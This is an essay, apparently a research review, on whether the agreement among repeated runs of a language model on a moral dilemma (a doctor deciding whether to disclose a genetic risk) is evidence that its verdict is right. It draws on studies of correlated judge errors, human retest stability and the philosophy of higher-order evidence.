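1. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and wrote each as a situation with two duties. A logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both.
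2. The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which made 780 prompts. The small model wrote eight arguments for each.
3. The same model compared every pair of arguments and chose the better one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, and training made the model more likely to write arguments like them.

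The researchers then tested the model on ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, posts from people seeking advice, and classic fables, none of which it had been trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
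| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the accepted moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent and more direct, and it used "must" and "should" far more often. But it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and did slightly worse on the fables. A user could easily have mistaken its consistency and firmer wording for a settled moral view.

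Restarts can miss an error if a model tends to side with whoever tells the story. In the doctor's case, twenty restarts might all end in "keep the secret" when the patient tells it, and all end in "disclose" when the sister does. Each set would look perfectly stable, but if only one verdict can be right, every run in one of the sets would be wrong.

The researchers also tried putting four selected examples in the prompt instead of training the model. This reduced flips caused by the order of the options to 2.1%, the lowest of any version, and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, the highest of any version, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from five.

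The consistency did not carry over to other tasks either. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the two arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The experiment was limited to one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The declines in validity were only two or three percentage points, and recognising the moral of a fable is a different skill from resolving a dilemma. The tests ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the order flips were probably noise. But two variants of the training also reduced order flips by about half, and neither reduced siding with the narrator. If training makes a model repeat its wrong verdicts as consistently as its right ones, agreement between its runs becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

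### Steady because the facts don't matter

A model that answered "disclose" whatever the facts were would give the same answer on every run, even when that answer was wrong. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that current models come close to this in how they reason. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell the truth and one about a broken promise. Another model rated the answers on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

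The rater placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for a typical group of people. The average stage for each of the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for the one about stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues conclude that training gave the models "a fixed rhetorical register" that they use regardless of the problem.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. A stage describes the type of reason, not the verdict or the facts behind it, so an argument for disclosure based on the right to life and an argument for secrecy based on the right to privacy could both count as stage 5. A careful philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues rely partly on an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, but this statistic is normally high only when the rated items clearly differ from one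 another. The narrow range of average stages is better evidence of sameness.

A more direct test is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes. The models in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* passed a similar test on medical dilemmas. Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the model has passed such a test on the dilemma in question.

### Whether other models restore independence

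Asking models from different companies should help if their errors have different causes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

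We can also calculate a likelihood ratio for agreement from Kohli's results. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those. They were therefore unanimous on 40% of the 720 items where the majority was right and on 10% of the 280 where it was wrong, a ratio of about 4. Unanimity raised the chance that the majority was right from 72% to 91%, whereas unanimity among independent judges would have raised it to 99.99%. The human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, so a "wrong" answer may only have been a minority view.

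*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that stronger models share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two chatbot responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general test set, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety test set, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average of 71%. With so few pairs, that difference may be due to chance, but voting brought no visible benefit.

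Using models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. On the general set, the errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models. Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone still did better, at 93.3%, because the weaker models made more errors.

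*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same link between accuracy and shared error in much larger groups of models, including one of 349 models. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly known connection.

Legal questions are somewhat closer to moral ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

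Different models also give similar answers on tasks that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Software scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity.

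The size of this effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used answers to unrelated requests for comparison, and these are bound to differ. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the unrelated answers a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

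Similar wording is weaker evidence of shared error than the studies with answer keys. Those studies suggest that a second model adds some independence, but much less than its separate name and maker would imply. If models from several companies all answered "disclose", one company's peculiarities could not explain the agreement, but a bias in the books, websites and human ratings that the companies share still could.

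### Where people divide and models do not

If models detected how contested a question is, their runs might at least vary more on dilemmas that divide people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared model and human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. For each dilemma, they ran a model at a temperature of 1 as many times as there were human comments, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

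Models came close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' split between verdicts differed from the human split by about 34 percentage points, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Using a panel of several models reduced the gap only to about 30 points. All the models tested are now old, and the human verdicts came from Reddit users, who don't represent humanity. An even split among commenters also doesn't show that both verdicts are equally good. Still, unanimous runs did not mean that the question was easy or that people agreed on it.

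The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons given by people and models into 60 moral values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The two top-ten lists shared nine values, so the models differed mainly in mentioning less common values less often.

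In the doctor's case, one such consideration might be how disclosure would affect the sisters' relationship. If this appears in none of the runs, their agreement is no evidence of whether it would change the verdict. More restarts would help only if the consideration sometimes appears in the model's reasoning.

### When the runs give different reasons

Agreement seems more impressive when runs reach the same verdict for different reasons. One run on the doctor's case might argue from the danger to the sister, another from her right to know about her own body, and a third from the limits of what a doctor can promise. The philosopher William Wimsatt defended the general idea, which he called robustness. He argued that a result deserves more trust when several independent methods lead to it, because they are unlikely to fail together.

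Suppose each of the three arguments has a 50% chance of being sound and sufficient to settle the case. If they fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds. This calculation leaves out the arguments for secrecy, but it shows why the variety of reasons could matter more than the number of runs.

Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion if the methods depend on each other in hidden ways. Three different arguments from a model's runs would not be independent if the model first leaned towards "disclose" and then wrote reasons to fit, because the same leaning would have produced all three.

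*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this when models give their verdict first. The researchers used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterwards. Another model classified the reasons, and the researchers scored them from −1 (all about duties) to 1 (all about consequences).

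Models referred more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards (an average score of 0.23) than when they reasoned first (0.05). Yet models that chose first were less likely to save the larger group, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always saving it, compared with 0.79 for models that reasoned first. The two measures cover partly different scenarios, but explanations given afterwards also matched the choices less closely in general.

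Samway and colleagues suggest that models may choose by learned associations and then construct a justification, though they cannot establish the cause. Variety among explanations written after a verdict should therefore be given little weight. Reasons written before the verdict are more likely to have influenced it, since they matched the choices more closely. But lock-in could still produce those reasons if the model's first sentence had already determined the verdict.

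Different models may give similar reasons for their verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91.2% of verdicts on average, and the people agreed on 88.1%. On everyday cases of wrongdoing, participants could also select the principles behind a verdict, such as harm or keeping promises. On a scale from 0 to 1, these selections overlapped more among the three models (0.69) than among the people (0.42) or between people and models (0.35).

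These models thus agreed slightly more than people did on verdicts and much more on reasons. By the robustness argument, the agreement among people is more impressive, because it holds despite greater differences in what they think matters. Machidon and colleagues themselves caution that the principles the models selected may not be what produced their verdicts. The same doubt applies to most research on moral reasoning in AI. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies of moral competence and found none that investigated whether a model's justifications were the basis for its verdicts.

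An experimenter could test this on the doctor's case by removing the reasons one at a time. In one version, no treatment exists, so warning the sister would not protect her health. In another, the doctor made no remark that could count as a promise with exceptions. In a third, the sister has said that she never wants to know about genetic risks. If several reasons support "disclose", the verdict might hold when any one of them is removed, but the share of runs that reach it should fall as more are removed. If every run still answered "disclose" with all of them removed, and gave new reasons instead, then the variety of reasons in the original runs was no evidence for that verdict.

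### The best case for trusting agreement

Unanimous restarts are better than no restarts, even when they reveal little about the model's biases. If all twenty restarts of the doctor's case had ended in "disclose", the first run's answer would probably not have depended on how its opening sentence happened to begin. The restarts actually split twelve to eight, so the answer may have depended on that wording.

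There is also an argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness. If a verdict follows from sound reasoning that the model can understand, nearly every run should find that reasoning and accept it. Mistakes vary more. Runs that get 17 × 24 wrong, for example, will often give different numbers, so twenty matching answers would be hard to explain if they were wrong. Agreement therefore has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more likely when the verdict is correct than when it is wrong.

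Much of that advantage disappears when a dilemma allows only two verdicts. One run may leave out the promise, another may overstate the danger and a third may get the sister's wishes wrong, yet all three can reach the same wrong answer. Even with several wrong answers available, as in the test on Colombian law, models that share a misconception tend to choose the same one. If training has made an unsound argument persuasive to a model, that argument will probably lead every run to the same conclusion, as a sound one would.

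Unanimous verdicts may usually be right because most of them are on clear moral cases, yet still be unreliable on contested ones. Suppose a model answers 80 clear questions and 20 contested ones. It is unanimous and right on all 80 clear questions. It is also unanimous on ten of the contested ones, but right on only five of those. Overall, 85 of its 90 unanimous verdicts are right, or 94%, but for a question known to be contested, the relevant figure is 50%. The doctor's case is contested, so a good record on clear questions, such as whether to steal from a friend, would add little support for a unanimous "disclose".

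Whole societies have shared moral errors, such as accepting slavery. A model trained only on the writings of such a society would probably defend slavery in every run, for a variety of reasons. Running it again would not expose the error. An objection from someone whose moral views had a different source might, if the model could recognise a good objection.

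## When differing verdicts are not a fault

Twelve of the twenty restarts on the doctor's case ended in "disclose" and eight in "keep the secret". The split could come from an incomplete question, crude answer categories or a close dilemma, and in each case a model could reason well in every run and still return both verdicts. If only one verdict can be right, at least eight runs were wrong, which would be a reason to call the model unreliable.

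### Four sources of spread

Some verdicts differ only because a run made a mistake, such as misreading the story, forgetting who made the promise, or arguing for secrecy and then writing "disclose". Running the identical prompt more times shows how common dissent is, and reading the dissenting runs shows whether they contain such mistakes. These mistakes also depend little on how strong the reasons are. If the experimenter changes the story so that the sister will die within a week unless someone warns her, and 5% of runs still answer "keep the secret", those runs are probably mistakes.

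A question can also omit facts that matter. The doctor's case omits whether early treatment would help the sister. Suppose 60% of runs assume that it would and 40% assume that it wouldn't. The experimenter can test this by writing two versions of the case, one for each assumption. If 96% of runs choose "disclose" when treatment helps and 6% do when it doesn't, the runs' different assumptions account for the original 60% share for "disclose", because 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 6% = 60%.

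Adding a fact in only one direction wouldn't show this, because any strong new reason to warn the sister would bring the runs together, whatever had divided them. The experimenter should also check whether the original runs that assumed a treatable disease were the ones that ended in "disclose".

When the considerations are nearly balanced, a small difference in emphasis can change the verdict. The simplest way to test for a close case is to add "undecided" to the list of answers. Another is to change one consideration by degrees, such as raising the sister's chance of having the disease from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40%. In a close case, the share of runs that answer "disclose" should rise with the risk. If it stays at 60%, the verdicts probably differ because of something other than the risk.

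Finally, vague categories can split a single consistent view into different verdicts. A model might conclude in every run that the doctor may tell the sister but doesn't have to. If it is then forced to choose between telling and not telling, its choice is arbitrary because both are acceptable. The experimenter can instead ask whether telling her is forbidden, allowed or required. If all twenty runs answer "allowed but not required", the twelve-to-eight split came from the original categories.

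These causes can act together, so it makes sense to start with the easiest check, sorting the existing answers into finer categories. Even a harmless cause can mislead someone who sees only one run, so an answer that recommends disclosure on the assumption that the disease is treatable should state that assumption.

### Verdicts and credences

A verdict is a choice, while a credence is a degree of belief. Suppose a model reports in every run that disclosure is 55% likely to be right. Its credence is stable, but if it has to pick one answer, its verdicts may split because it favors disclosure only slightly. Another model's verdicts might split in the same way even though it reports 97% for whichever verdict it reaches.

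Converting every report to a credence in the same verdict makes the difference visible. If exactly one of the two verdicts is right, a run that is 97% confident in "keep the secret" has a credence of 3% in "disclose". Twelve runs at 97% and eight at 3% have a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If each run had instead given 55% to its own verdict, the tally would still be twelve to eight, but the credences would be 55% and 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

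| | Stated confidence near 55% | Stated confidence near 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Low spread (nearly all runs agree) | Every run finds the case close and leans the same way. | Every run is sure of the same verdict. It may be right, or the runs may share an error. |
| High spread (such as twelve to eight) | The runs nearly agree on how close the case is and differ mainly in the forced choice. | The runs are nearly certain of opposite verdicts, so many are badly overconfident. |

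Only the combination of high spread and high confidence shows a fault without further evidence, as in the earlier example of leanings split 60/40. Low spread with low confidence is reasonable, because someone who thinks disclosure is 55% likely to be right, and has no other reason to prefer either option, should choose it every time.

Perhaps few models report a steady 55%, however. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one everyday event was, given another. For example, they rated how likely traffic was to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 items, and eight reasoning models rated each item 30 times.

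The models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Their ratings were closest to people's on items people found very likely or very unlikely, and furthest on the uncertain ones. If models also avoid the middle on moral questions, a stated confidence of 97% may partly reflect how they use the scale. An experimenter could check this by asking about cases designed to be evenly balanced and seeing whether the ratings ever approach 50%.

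### Why a verdict share is not a credence

The share of runs in which a model says "disclose" can differ from its confidence that the doctor should tell the sister. A model that was 60% confident and always gave its best answer would say "disclose" in every run, for a share of 100%. To produce a 60% share, it would have to pick its answer at random, with a 60% chance of picking "disclose".

Models choose at random badly even when a prompt asks them to. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 separate requests to test three Gemini models, which were told to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Each model almost never inspected one of the servers, so an attacker who always targeted that server would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a patrol that chose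 evenly.

The failure also appeared in simpler tasks. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit with its reasoning turned off, it gave one digit a 66% probability and another 31%. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. Assistant training may therefore concentrate a model's answers, which could make its moral verdicts look more settled too.

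The order of the options also affected the results. Models asked to pick evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down", they favoured "left" and "right", which had moved to the middle. The share of moral verdicts for "disclose" can be biased in the same way if that option always appears in the same position.

Verdict share also depends on the temperature the experimenter chooses. If the model answered the doctor's case with a single token, a 60% share for "disclose" at a temperature of 1 would become 55% at 2 and 88% at 0.2, even though the model and its reasons were the same. The effect is harder to predict when pages of reasoning come before the verdict, but there is still no special temperature at which the share equals a belief. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10 and never obtained the distribution they had asked for.

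Their prompts told the models to choose at random, which moral prompts don't do, so the results don't show that verdict share is unrelated to how close a model finds a case. A twelve-to-eight split is still a reason to suspect that the model finds the case closer than one with a twenty-to-nothing split, but it can't be converted into a probability that disclosure is right.

### When models can decline to choose

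Adding an "undecided" option is a good test for near balance only if models use it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, use one. The models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank before their diagnosis.

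The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier experiment with people. Nine pairs differed in one attribute and five in two or more. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times at a temperature of 1. Each run started fresh, but within a run the model could see its earlier answers.

With only the two patients to choose from, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time. For the eight models with published figures, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among these figures, the 3.0% for GPT-4o is doubtful because the paper's detailed results for that model imply about 0.1%.

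The comparison with people also mixes two kinds of variation. The 17.3% measures disagreement between people, which could be just as high if nobody ever changed their mind. The models' figures measure how often one model departs from its own usual choice. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a single system might advise everyone, so its answers should reflect the range of views in the population. That is a reason to want varied answers from a public adviser, but it doesn't show that a model is too certain when it always gives the same answer.

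The researchers then added the option "Flip a coin". People used it at similar rates across the pairs, while most models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so.

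So even if no run chose "undecided" or asked whether the disease was treatable, the doctor's case could still be close or its description incomplete. A better test is to change the facts gradually, or to say in some runs that the disease is treatable and in others that it isn't, because this doesn't rely on the model to report a difficulty.

Some models were consistently undecided when they answered each pair in a clean context. Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin flip on two pairs in which the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so on one. An experiment that offered only the two patients as options would have recorded a preference or a split in these cases and missed the stable judgment that neither patient should have priority.

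Two results at other temperatures need caution. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always chose the coin, but much of their text was gibberish, so this was probably a breakdown rather than hesitation. GPT-4o also reversed its choice between two patients who differed by one drink a day, always choosing one at temperatures of 0 and 2 and always choosing the other at 1. Five other models showed the same reversal or nearly so. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly, so it shouldn't reverse a unanimous choice and then restore it. A difference in how the researchers presented or recorded the pair seems more likely.

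Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. Before training, the models never chose to flip a coin. After training, they often did, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had not flipped, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

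That may be too harsh, because the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing. If one person hesitates over a pair and another doesn't, no model can predict both from the pair alone. Two simple statistical methods fitted to the same data predicted 64% and 67% of choices, and the best of the trained language models predicted 66%.

People can also be indecisive when they don't find the reasons balanced. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article, Hosseini suggests that people may hesitate because they don't want to accept agency (Fetzer, 2026). Someone might think that the younger patient has the stronger claim and still prefer a coin toss to deciding who lives. The models could then be more decisive because they are less reluctant to take responsibility, even if they are just as uncertain as people. The experiment also included no models released in 2026, so current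 ones may behave differently.

### People asked the same question twice

Restarting a model is more like asking one person repeatedly than like asking a crowd. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One experiment had 30 participants and another had 82. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their attributes to make these pairs harder to recognise.

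In the larger experiment, individuals made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided the participants. Allowing for differences between people, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to one of these harder pairs would differ roughly 20% of the time. Accidental choices explain little of this, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

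These figures are a better comparison for the models' 0.2% to 6.2% than the disagreement between people, because they also measure departures from a usual choice. On this evidence, the models were steadier than people are on hard pairs but, in several cases, less steady than people are on easy ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pairs and the models' figures average over easy and hard ones.

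Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Answers were also less stable when a participant's other choices suggested that they found the pair difficult.

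The researchers then tried to separate noise from real changes of view. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less as more time passed, a trend that a constant rate of careless answers would not produce. Some people came to rely on fewer attributes, and others changed erratically. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI trained on people's moral choices should follow considered changes but ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Differences between restarts of one AI model can't come from reconsidering a view, because nothing happens to the model in between.

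Retests of other dilemmas give similar rates. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment on dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Between sessions about a week apart, 8% to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, changed their answer about whether the agent should act. A third session suggested that few of the changes were reasoned. People who had changed once were more likely to change again. Fewer than one in five of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

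*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), by Helzer and others, retested 122 adults on similar dilemmas. Participants' average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, which the researchers considered highly consistent. But an average can hide reversals, because someone who switches from "yes" to "no" on one dilemma and from "no" to "yes" on another keeps the same average.

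Expertise doesn't seem to remove order effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of a series of moral scenarios influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In 2015 they found that such effects persisted when philosophers had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, and among those who said they already had a stable opinion. The shifts that Tennant and colleagues found therefore have a human parallel, although they reversed the order of reasons within a scenario, not the order of whole scenarios.

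Many experiments on wording give each version to a different group of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design alone can't give an accurate estimate of how far wording affects moral judgment. Suppose 60% of one group favour disclosure, and 50% of another group favour it when given a different wording. The wording may have changed the answers of one person in ten, or of many more people in opposite directions. Giving both wordings to the same people solves this problem, but they may remember their first answer. Restarts avoid both problems because the same model can answer each wording with no memory of the other.

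For the same reason, people's retest figures aren't an exact standard for models. Participants who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to appear consistent, which would make them look steadier than they are. But their mood, tiredness and thoughts between sessions can also change their answers, which has no counterpart when a model is restarted. The figures do show that someone can hold firm views on clear cases and still waver on close ones, so a split on the doctor's case doesn't prove that a model lacks moral views. They don't show that the wavering is harmless, since few of the changes in the week-apart retest seem to have come from further thought or discussion.

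## What to believe on learning that another run would have disagreed

Suppose a user reads only the first run on the doctor's case, and its two pages convince her that the doctor should tell the sister. She then learns that eight of the twenty restarts ended in "keep the secret". The facts of the case haven't changed, and she still has the argument that persuaded her. But if the software had drawn a different token near the start, she might have read two pages for the other side and found those convincing. Philosophers have written a good deal about what people should believe when they learn that an accident shaped one of their beliefs, though their examples usually involve a choice of university or a religious upbringing.

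### Oxford, Harvard and the random draw

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen could have gone to Harvard or Oxford for graduate study, and he chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. There he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, denied that any truths are analytic. Cohen (2000) recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that he worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He thought that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

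He didn't mean that he had no reasons. His point was that the choice of university explained the difference between him and the Harvard graduates, and that having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. He turned the worry into a general argument:

1. It is irrational to believe one claim rather than its rival if you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
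3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people raised to believe the opposite.

It follows that many ordinary religious, political and philosophical beliefs are irrational. Cohen found it hard to fault the premises or accept the conclusion, and he wasn't sure the argument was sound. In an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot argues that it is fallacious. Even if it is sound, it doesn't undermine every inherited belief. A person taught that the earth is round would have believed it flat if taught that instead, but she can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round.

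Cohen also considered the defence that each school knows the deeper case for its own view. This explains how intelligent people can disagree, but it doesn't help any of them decide, because an Oxford graduate can assume that Harvard had an equally deep case for the other side. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) agrees that the belief is undermined if the rival reasons are just as weighty and each side only knows its own better. The user who read one run is in that position, since she has seen a detailed case for disclosure and none for secrecy. Unlike Cohen, she can learn the other side's case in ten minutes by reading one of the eight dissenting runs.

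This also changes a related puzzle. Ballantyne (2014), in *Counterfactual Philosophers*, argues that we may have to abandon some philosophical beliefs once we consider the philosophers the world might have had but doesn't, such as talented people who chose other careers or died young. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports a talk in which Ballantyne claimed that if such people had examined someone's best arguments, they would very likely have found reasons to abandon the conclusion. Other missing philosophers might have answered those objections. Fantl (2020), in *Knowing Our Limits*, summarises Ballantyne's reply that this would only leave us unsure which side was correct.

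Pigliucci's response was "so what?", because these philosophers don't exist and nobody can read their objections. Anyone can read the objections from a restarted run, though. They are limited to what this particular model can produce, so they still leave out objections that only other philosophers would have thought of.

### Evidence about how well one has reasoned

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that affected someone's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Examples include Cohen's choice of university and the random draw behind a run. Learning of such an influence can provide higher-order evidence. First-order evidence concerns the question itself, while higher-order evidence concerns how well someone has reasoned about it. The sister's risk is therefore first-order evidence about what the doctor should do, and the tally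 of twelve to eight is higher-order evidence about the runs.

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) illustrates the force of evidence that one's own reasoning may be faulty. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she is unaffected and it is correct. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) uses similar cases, including a hospital doctor who settles on a treatment and then learns how long he has gone without sleep. Christensen observes that such a person has to bracket some of his original evidence, which means not relying on it even though it may point to the right answer.

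Elga thinks Cohen's case depends on a detail Cohen left open. Oxford and Harvard may have taught the same standards of reasoning, and students at both may have broken them by trusting the local experts too much. Then Cohen, like the pilot, had evidence that he had reasoned in a way he himself considered bad, and he should have lost confidence. But if the schools taught different standards and the students at each applied them perfectly, Elga argues, the news gave Cohen no special reason for doubt.

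Runs of one model share the same weights and prompt, so they seem comparable to students taught the same standards. If those standards settle the doctor's case, then either the eight runs or the twelve misapplied them. Even Elga, who often lets people keep beliefs they hold because of a coin toss, should therefore advise less confidence here. This argument would not apply if the model's standards don't settle the case, or if a run acquires standards as it goes, for instance by opening with the claim that medicine depends on patients' trust and then judging everything by it.

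White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, suspects that worries of this kind are really worries about disagreement. Vavova replies that a belief can be undermined even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, the lack of dissent would not reassure someone who found out. Likewise, a user who learned that a developer had rewarded a model for always favouring secrecy should distrust its verdicts for secrecy, even if all twenty runs agreed.

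### Moving towards the verdict share

The user could respond to the tally by lowering her credence from 97% towards the verdict share of 60%. The best argument for this comes from a thought experiment by Vavova. A participant watches a short video, reads some data and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. An email then tells her that half the participants saw hidden images that primed them to misread the data, and that all of those people reached the conclusion the images suggested. The experimenters won't say which group she was in.

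She can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that answer relies on the judgment in question. Vavova proposes that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means not based on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A run that reached "disclose" therefore can't dismiss the eight others on the ground that disclosure is right.

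Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise, but the answer depends on how likely it is that the person was primed and how much priming reduces accuracy. Suppose that participants who weren't primed are right 90% of the time and primed ones 50% of the time. Someone should then be 70% confident if the chance that they were primed is 50%, 78% confident if it is 30%, and 62% confident if it is 70%. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, agree that the reduction depends on how unreliable the person is, and add that it also depends on the quality of other sources.

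In the doctor's case, this reasoning rules out 97% confidence for anyone who sets the arguments aside. It supports moving towards the 60% verdict share, but it doesn't show where to stop. If only one verdict can be right, either 60% of the runs are right or 40% are. A user who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should give a randomly chosen run a 50% chance of being right. To do better, she needs to know how often this model's majorities are correct. If majorities of about this size had been right on 80% of comparable questions, she should be about 80% confident in "disclose". She can use the verdict share to set her confidence only if she has such a record or the likelihoods used earlier to assess agreement, and on contested moral questions she has neither.

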